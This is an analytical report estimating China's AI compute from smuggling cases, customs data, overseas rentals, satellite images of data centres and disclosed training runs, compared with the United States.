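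Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower than either original range and starts higher than both. This would be justified if the two methods made unrelated errors, which would often offset each other. But five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both methods depend on much of the same journalism. If reporters have exaggerated the trade, both estimates will be too high. The figure of 180,000, from the diversion estimate, is therefore a more cautious minimum than 290,000.

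### How far the three smuggling estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist's paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the first detailed estimate. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025.

| Estimate | H100e in 2024 | H100e in 2025 | Total through 2025 |
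|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Most of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and counted each chip as an H100. Epoch AI's version of the CNAS estimate is lower, at 103,000 H100e, because about a third of its chips are older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI's total is well above ChinaTalk's because it assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which are rated at about 2.5 H100e each.

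The estimates are similar, but this only weakly confirms them because they share so much evidence. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the resale market. The estimates also rely on the same news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to the Supermicro indictment.

For CNAS, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual banned chips. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 individual chips. If every seller had that much, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips in December 2024. But most sellers gave no figure, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers could have been advertising the same stock. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

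Grey-market prices are some evidence of how scarce the chips are. In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the US and arrived within weeks, according to reports that Grunewald and Fist collected. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. AsiaOne's source said this was about three times the price a year earlier. The price comes from one person, and chip prices may have risen elsewhere too. Still, buyers would probably not pay that much if smugglers were meeting the demand.

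### Customs records and seizures

Trade statistics provide a partial check that doesn't depend on informants. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because smugglers have a reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

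The missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, the price in one of Epoch AI's smaller cases, or 180,000 at the prices in the Supermicro case. Either amount is between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling, a plausible share for a single route.

But trade records often disagree for ordinary reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to Singapore and a trader there sends it on to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Goods that only pass through a Malaysian port may not count as Malaysian exports. The customs category for servers also includes many without AI chips. Differences in how countries value goods are usually too small to explain a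 sixfold gap, but indirect shipping could explain much of it.

Malaysia's own imports are even harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million the year before that. Tom's Hardware notes that the surge might reflect smuggling or Malaysia's growing data-centre industry. Buyers also had reason to hurry because the US was about to introduce the AI Diffusion Rule. Southeast Asia's data centres serve customers all over the world, including Chinese companies that rent there legally, so Grunewald and Fist make a weak argument when they say the region has too few AI start-ups to need all the chips Nvidia sells through Singapore.

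C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit trade, found public records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher. Some of the universities' chips could have entered China legally, before the US restricted them. The findings show that the trade reaches ordinary public institutions, but the shipments are worth less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian data.

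The largest figure in the C4ADS study, $4.6 billion, is the value of all the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found that the company's owners may have ties to China, but this doesn't show that the chips went there. Nvidia found most of the chips in the company's data centres.

Seizures are also tiny compared with the estimates. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers showed reporters 72 servers worth about $13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure in October. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips onward since 2025, so its officers now have a clear reason to stop such shipments. The small seizures could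 mean that few chips are smuggled or that customs officers miss nearly all of them. The seized servers never reached China, so they don't belong in any total for the country.

Smuggled chips can be less useful than legal ones because Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Repairs matter most in large clusters, where faults are frequent and one failed chip can interrupt a training run on thousands of others.

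### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites Tencent as an example of legal renting before the November 2026 rule. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Some Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but much less is known about this. Carnegie Endowment thinks they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

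No public record shows how much compute Chinese customers rent in total. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would answer. In August 2026 the US government was still trying to map these rentals, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The widest published range comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which puts Chinese use at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The two ends answer different questions. The lower one is an estimate of what Chinese companies are known to rent, based on press reports. The upper one is an estimate of all the compute in the world that anyone could rent:

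1. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had supplied about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
3. Removing the compute that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through Nvidia's unidentified customers reduces this to about 9 million.

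The figure is an upper limit, because Chinese companies could have used all 9 million only if no other customer rented any. King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000. That estimate may still be too low, since it includes only reported deals.

ChinaTalk tried to correct for unreported deals and estimated 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a range to each known project, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle provides to ByteDance. It then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a guess, like the detection rate in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and ChinaTalk calls this the most uncertain part of its count.

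Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs at the biggest sites, though ChinaTalk also doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Alibaba's and ByteDance's use of Southeast Asian data centres for training is further evidence that they can. If the chips training a model are all in one building in Johor, the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The delay would matter if a company combined chips from many distant sites in one run. According to a reader's comment on the article, a different obstacle is that Chinese rules restrict the export of user data that a developer might want to train on.

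In October 2026, before the new US restrictions, the Washington think tank Institute for Progress projected that the compute Chinese firms could use in overseas data centres would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, as Kok and colleagues reported. ChinaTalk had already counted about 1 million in April. If both figures were right, Chinese companies would have rented almost no additional compute between April and the end of 2026, which is unlikely because they were rushing to secure more. ChinaTalk may have included clusters that were not yet running, or its multiplier may have been too high.

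The institute also expected overseas chips to make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News. Together, the two projections imply about 5.6 million H100e inside China by then, roughly three times what ChinaTalk counted there in spring 2026. If domestic production and imports grew more slowly, the rented share would be larger.

Wang of Hutong Research estimated in November 2026 that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Kok and colleagues report this percentage without giving a number of chips or explaining how Wang calculated it. Wang's estimate is fairly close to the 37% implied by ChinaTalk's figures. But the percentage could be right even if the underlying amounts are wrong, because overestimating both rented and domestic compute by half gives the same share.

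Rental figures also depend on what counts as rented. The Carnegie Endowment says Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, so some of the chips under contract may not exist yet. A company may also rent a chip for only a few weeks. Adding up contracts will therefore give a higher total than counting the chips Chinese companies are using on a particular day.

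### Chips that appear in more than one count

Adding the totals for the three channels can count the same chip twice. Megaspeed is the clearest example. An estimate of rented chips might include all 136,000 chips it imported, on the assumption that a cloud company rents out what it buys. An estimate of smuggled chips might include the 50,000 of these that Nvidia could not find. Adding the two estimates would count those 50,000 chips twice. They are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, three times the size of Tencent's deal in Japan.

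The H200s raise a similar problem because a Chinese company can buy them legally under a US licence and run them in a data centre outside the mainland. Such a chip belongs in the count of legal purchases but could also appear in an estimate of overseas compute. If an intermediary later brings it into the mainland without Beijing's approval, an investigator who finds it on sale there might take it for a smuggled chip. Analysts can avoid these errors by recording each chip's owner and location separately.

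The evidence on smuggling also overlaps. The $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found may include servers from the Supermicro case, and the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian data may include chips from either of these. Epoch AI avoids most of this double counting by averaging its diversion and resale estimates, which measure the same chips. Its total of 660,000 H100e already covers every route into China, so adding the Malaysian gap would count chips twice.

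## China's compute as a share of America's

China has about one seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Customs-based estimates that Epoch AI published in October 2026 put 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI counted chips by location, so these estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. If rented chips are included, Chinese developers can use perhaps a fifth as much compute as there is in the United States. The fraction is about one fourteenth if only chips that Chinese companies own and bought legally are counted.

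### Four published shares

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited older Epoch AI estimates, drawn from a database of known large clusters, that gave the United States about 70% of world compute and China roughly 15%. Epoch AI's two newer datasets, which start from chip sales and customs records, give China smaller shares. ChinaTalk's count, which includes rented chips, gives China about 14%.

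| Source | Date described | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao, citing cluster data | 2025 | Known large clusters | about 15% | about 70% |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | end of 2025 | Chips companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | just over 5% | 71% for five companies alone |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Chips bought, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad | about 14% | no estimate |
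| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips by location, including Chinese-made ones | about 10% | 72% |

The cluster data are the weakest basis for estimating a country's share of compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same kind of data, treated the figures for China's compute as lower bounds because the database included only verified systems and China discloses little about its own. China's 15% share could still be too high if the database missed a larger fraction of the compute in other countries, and the newer estimates suggest that 15% was too high.

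The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI, which uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought the chips sold by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned less compute at the end of 2025 than any one of the top American cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total. Other American companies also own chips, so one fourteenth slightly overstates China's compute relative to America's on this measure.

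Chip ownership is a poor measure of how much compute developers can use in either country. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. The ownership dates are also approximate, because Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the seller records the revenue. That can be when a server maker takes delivery, weeks or months before anyone switches the chip on.

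Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so for its customs-based estimate, Epoch AI tracks them from there through trade records and adds an estimate of China's own production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. If China has 18% of the chips but 10% of the compute, the average chip there has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. The report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but its main percentages match those in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

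ChinaTalk estimated its total of 2.8 million H100e in two ways. One writer added up the chips China had obtained, and another worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models. They compared results only at the end and found nearly the same number. The match supports the estimate, but both methods have wide margins of error, so it may be partly luck. The 90% range for the first method is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, or 9% to 24% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk took as the world total. ChinaTalk also did not subtract chips that have worn out.

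### Getting from 5% to 10%

Most of the gap between the two Epoch AI figures disappears once the ownership figure includes the chips it leaves out.

The largest omission is smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. Those shares imply totals of about 2 million H100e for China and 22 million for the world. Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world total, or about 1.15 million H100e.

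Adding the smuggled chips to China's total does not change the world total. Nvidia sold them to someone, so Epoch AI had already counted them as belonging to another owner. Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover chips from smaller Chinese designers such as T-Head and Cambricon, so those chips have to be added to both totals. ChinaTalk puts them at about 200,000 H100e.

The last column of this table assumes that the United States has 72% of the world's compute.

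| Chips included | China's total, H100e | Share of world | Relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought legally | 1.15 million | 5% | 7% |
| plus smuggled chips | 1.81 million | 8% | 11% |
| plus chips from other Chinese designers | 2.01 million | 9% | 13% |
| plus chips rented abroad | 3.04 million | 14% | 19% |

The third row and the customs-based estimate both measure roughly the compute located in China. The third row gives 9%, and Epoch AI's customs data give about 10%. This difference is too small to mean much, since the two figures cover different periods and a world total of 20 million instead of 22 million would raise 9% to 10%. Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty. China's share would be about 7% with Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled compute (290,000 H100e) and about 13% with its high estimate (1.6 million). At the high estimate, smuggled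 chips would make up more than half of the compute in China.

The fourth row uses ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e rented abroad. Across ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, the compute available to Chinese companies would be 16% to 24% of the compute located in the United States. This comparison slightly overstates China's share, because the 72% excludes data centres that American companies use in other countries.

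All these shares depend on rated arithmetic speed, which understates the H20's value for inference. Counting each of the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought as a full H100 would add almost 1.3 million H100 equivalents to China's total and raise the share located there from 9% to about 14%. This is at best a rough guide to inference capacity, since it adjusts only the H20. Huawei's chips would need a downward adjustment, at least for training.

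### China's official figures

Chinese officials publish national totals in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS; 1 EFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS). Tao gives the official figure for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. Reports in 2026 gave a figure of 1,882 EFLOPS.

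To compare these totals with H100e, the first step is to match the number format. H100e uses eight-bit speed, and an H100 does about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 0.99 PFLOPS. The official figure for June 2025 is therefore equal to

788,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.99 PFLOPS = about 800,000 H100s

Dividing by the H100's eight-bit speed instead would give 400,000, half the correct answer. If the two later figures are also in FP16, they equal about 1.6 million and 1.9 million H100s.

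Those results look close to the 2 million H100e estimated above, but they depend on which number format is assumed. The reader who quoted the speech did not give one, and China has not always used FP16. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS in FP32, a 32-bit format. An H100 delivers only about 0.067 PFLOPS on ordinary FP32 work, so 300 EFLOPS would equal 4.5 million H100s. The target covered the country's total computing capacity, including supercomputers and hundreds of ordinary data centres, so China was not planning to have that many AI chips.

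The increase in the second half of 2025 is also hard to explain. The research firm IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year, and the figure in the speech was about 50% higher. If these figures are in FP16, the rise from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS would equal about 810,000 H100s in six months. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in all of 2025, and even if all of them were its fastest model, they would equal only about 625,000 H100s. Smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese makers could account for part of the difference, but officials may also have changed what they count.

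Even when the format is right, the official totals cover machines installed in China, whoever owns them, and leave out anything rented abroad. They also don't measure how much the machines are used. Tao describes a policy of building ahead of demand, with local government subsidies and more than 30 cities developing AI computing centres, so some of the chips may be little used.

### Why China's share of data-centre power is higher

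China looks much closer to the United States when compute is measured by electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis report (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), puts the capacity of Chinese data centres at more than 24 gigawatts (GW), compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. That is 43% of US capacity, about three times China's share on the customs-based measure.

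But these figures cover all data centres, including those that run websites and store files. If Chinese operators filled all 24 GW with Huawei chips as densely as the company's site at Horinger, described below, they would have more than 11 million H100e. No estimate of China's compute is close to that, so most of the capacity must be used for other work or sitting empty. Everlyn and colleagues report both high vacancy and a shortage of capacity suitable for AI. They add that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so the source of any share based on power needs careful checking.

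China's computing capacity is limited more by access to chips than by access to buildings or electricity. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, with few of the power shortages and local protests that slow construction in the United States.

### Which way the share is moving

China's compute is growing, but its share is falling. Epoch AI found that the share Chinese companies own was already declining before 2026. In the first half of 2026, according to 何, the United States took 78% of new compute, up from its average of 72% since 2022. That left 22% for all other countries, including China.

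To keep a constant share of new compute, China would have to increase the amount it adds each year as fast as the rest of the world does. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts that growth at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Huawei's output is growing more slowly: Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.9 times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, and more than two-thirds of them will be Ascend 950s, which have a lower rated speed than the 910C.

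Chinese designers will probably make 1.1 million H100e in 2026. China would need another 1.2 million from abroad to match a tenth of Nvidia's output, and more if Google's own chips are counted. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

More memory alone would not reverse the trend. By Epoch AI's estimate, if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Imported chips could make a difference sooner. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong equal about 30% of all the compute located in China at the end of 2025. If Beijing admitted them, that one delivery would interrupt the decline only briefly.

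China may be losing ground faster in inference than in rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, or running models through long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The difference reflects improvements in memory and the links between chips. China probably gained less from these because it has few of the newest chips, although its large stock of H20s gave it a better starting position.

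Renting computing capacity overseas had been helping China. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues expected the overseas data-centre capacity that large Chinese technology companies lease to double to about 4 GW by 2029. That forecast is out of date because the US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for chips going to many such sites.

### How satellite images become a chip estimate

Researchers can use satellite images to check individual sites without relying on customs records or smuggling cases. The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus had about 81,000 H100e in operation, roughly 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

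AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. Epoch AI has compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The calculation then has three steps:

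IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

H100e = number of chips × rated speed relative to an H100

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the power per chip includes a share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network.

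Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Only about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use, which reduces the figure to about 216 MW. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their combined power at 170 MW.

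Satellite images give quite direct evidence that they were running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghost images around them because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades moved in between.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming a chip goes into service four months after its sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At 0.76 H100e for a 910C and about 0.34 for a 910B, the total is 82,000 H100e, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

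The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, but even the upper end is only 13% of Colossus 2's 1.1 million. The error could be larger if an analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much. The model has done well when they have identified the equipment correctly. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

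Horinger holds only about 4% of the 2 million H100e estimated for China, so it cannot confirm the national total, but it can help test whether that total is far too low. If China had several times as much compute, satellite images should show many sites at least as large as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, a VNET site in Ulanqab and a Huawei site in Wuhu. This is reasonable evidence against a much higher total, though the compute could be spread across many smaller sites.

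### The largest single clusters

A national total doesn't show how many chips a developer can use together, which matters most for training. Tao notes that when the overall gap seemed to be about fivefold, RAND, an American research institute, thought the US lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. The site estimates for 2026, mostly from Epoch AI, show an even larger gap.

| Site | Owner | Date | H100e |
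|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | July 2026 | 1,100,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | May 2026 | 760,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei | August 2026 | 81,000 |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | September 2025 | 66,000 |

Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025. Its owner shares it with other companies, so a single training run may not use the whole site. But to assemble anything similar in China, a developer would have to combine a dozen or more of the country's largest data centres.

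Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the 60 or so largest sites in Epoch AI's database were in China. That count is weaker evidence than the comparison of individual sites, because most of the data centres in the database are American. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%.

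The gap between the largest Chinese and American sites will probably widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, after Huawei opens a building for its Ascend 950 chips. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 3.7 million by then, so Horinger's compute would fall from 7% of the largest American site's to about 4%.

Other Chinese sites may overtake Horinger before that. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now, and would make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve customers and has no current plans to train models on them.

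The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab could be much larger. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for up to 800 MW of IT power for two large internet companies. The builders delivered the first 120 MW within a year, at a fifth of American costs. With the same chips as Horinger, the finished campus would hold about 380,000 H100e, or a third of what Colossus 2 had in July 2026. It would need about half a million Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei is likely to make in all of 2026.

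## The compute behind Chinese and American training runs

Several Chinese developers publish enough about their models for outsiders to calculate the compute used to train them. The largest of these runs took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for the American model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP by its estimate, some 50 times the compute used to train DeepSeek's largest model of 2026. The gap between individual runs is much wider than the gap between the two countries' total compute.

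### The formula, and a check on it

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or parts of words. The weights that training adjusts are also called parameters. Most of the arithmetic happens in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a simple formula gives its approximate size:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which is 2 FLOP. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. Only active parameters count, meaning those the model uses for a given token, which in many models are a small fraction of the total.

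DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours provide a check on its estimated training compute. Dividing that compute by the reported 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800s gives an average of 327 trillion operations a second per chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's peak as 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's chips ran at about a third of that speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in eight-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast, and the chips ran at about a sixth of their eight-bit peak.

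Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. A result of 2% or 90% would have meant that at least one of the figures was probably wrong. But this check cannot detect work that DeepSeek left out of both the token count and the chip-hours.

DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get its widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million. That figure covers one successful run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time, as well as salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two other Chinese developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $45 million.

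Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) gives a training cost of under $300,000 for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but this covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

### Newer models

In this table, "disclosed" means the developer published both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. All totals except Grok 4's come from the formula.

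| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ | disclosed |
| Huawei Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1×10²⁵ | disclosed |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8×10²⁴ | disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10²⁴ | disclosed |
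| Z.ai GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8×10²⁴ | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ | disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 to 2.1×10²⁵ | estimated |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | unknown | unknown | about 5×10²⁶ | estimated by Epoch AI |

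The V4 and K2 figures come from the developers' technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025). K3's active parameter count comes from its model card, *Kimi K3*, by Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. The range for K3 assumes that Moonshot trained it on at least as many tokens as K2 and no more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as the top of that range.

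A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists GLM-5.1, the successor to GLM-5, at 754 billion parameters and V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion. V4-Pro is more than twice as large as GLM-5.1 but has only about a fifth more active parameters than GLM-5.

The comparison with Grok 4 is less exact than the one between Chinese models, because Epoch AI had to estimate Grok 4's training compute from outside the company, and the estimate may include later stages of training that the formula leaves out. Grok 4 also dates from mid-2025. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so American developers may well have completed larger runs by late 2026.

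DeepSeek has fallen behind the trend of fivefold annual growth. Its pre-training compute tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, while growth at the trend rate would have multiplied it by more than eight. Moonshot may have come closer, with a three- to sevenfold increase in the year from K2 to K3.

### Why the runs are so much smaller

China has enough chips for training runs far larger than V4-Pro's. At the per-chip speed DeepSeek reached with V3, pre-training V4-Pro would take 8.2 million H800-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could finish in about five weeks, at a rental cost of roughly $16 million. All the AI chips in China, about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, could finish in four hours if they could be connected.

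A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 425 million chip-hours, or almost five years on the same 10,000-chip cluster. Huawei's Horinger campus, which has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, would need seven months, even if it did no other work and its Ascend chips trained as efficiently as H800s.

The obstacle to a Chinese training run as large as the American ones is the number of chips that one developer can use together for months. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. At a third of peak speed, that would be enough for six training runs the size of Grok 4's. But the chips are split among dozens of competing developers, who use many of them to serve customers, and large Ascend clusters have reached only a small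 fraction of their rated speed.

V4-Pro's size alone does not show that DeepSeek lacked the chips to train a bigger model. With a 10,000-chip cluster, DeepSeek could have trained a model on three times as much compute in under four months. It may have had fewer than 10,000 chips to spare, or wanted them for experiments and customers. A model with more active parameters also needs more compute for every answer, so a developer that expects to be short of chips for inference has a reason to keep its models small even if it could train larger ones.

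### What the totals leave out

The formula covers one pass through the training data. Before that, developers run smaller experiments, generate data and train models that they never release.

Even a successful run can lose work when the model's error suddenly jumps and the developer has to go back to an earlier saved version. DeepSeek had notable trouble with this on V4 and found that going back did not stop the jumps from recurring. It fixed the problem partly by having the model choose its experts using slightly older parameters. This made training about 20% slower while in use, but DeepSeek turned it on only after a jump, so it slowed the whole run only slightly. Moonshot reported no such jumps for K2.

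The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. This makes little difference when the texts are short. But after an initial stage, DeepSeek trained V4 on texts of at least 64,000 tokens, and eventually on texts of a million, so V4's real totals are higher than those in the table.

A larger omission is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. DeepSeek trained a separate V4 specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and made versions of each for different amounts of reasoning. It then used distillation, training a single model to imitate all of these specialists, which DeepSeek had made itself.

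Moonshot did something similar for K3. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort. Across training and testing, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which a model can practise tasks. Converting that number into FLOP would require knowing how long each sandbox ran and how much the model wrote in it.

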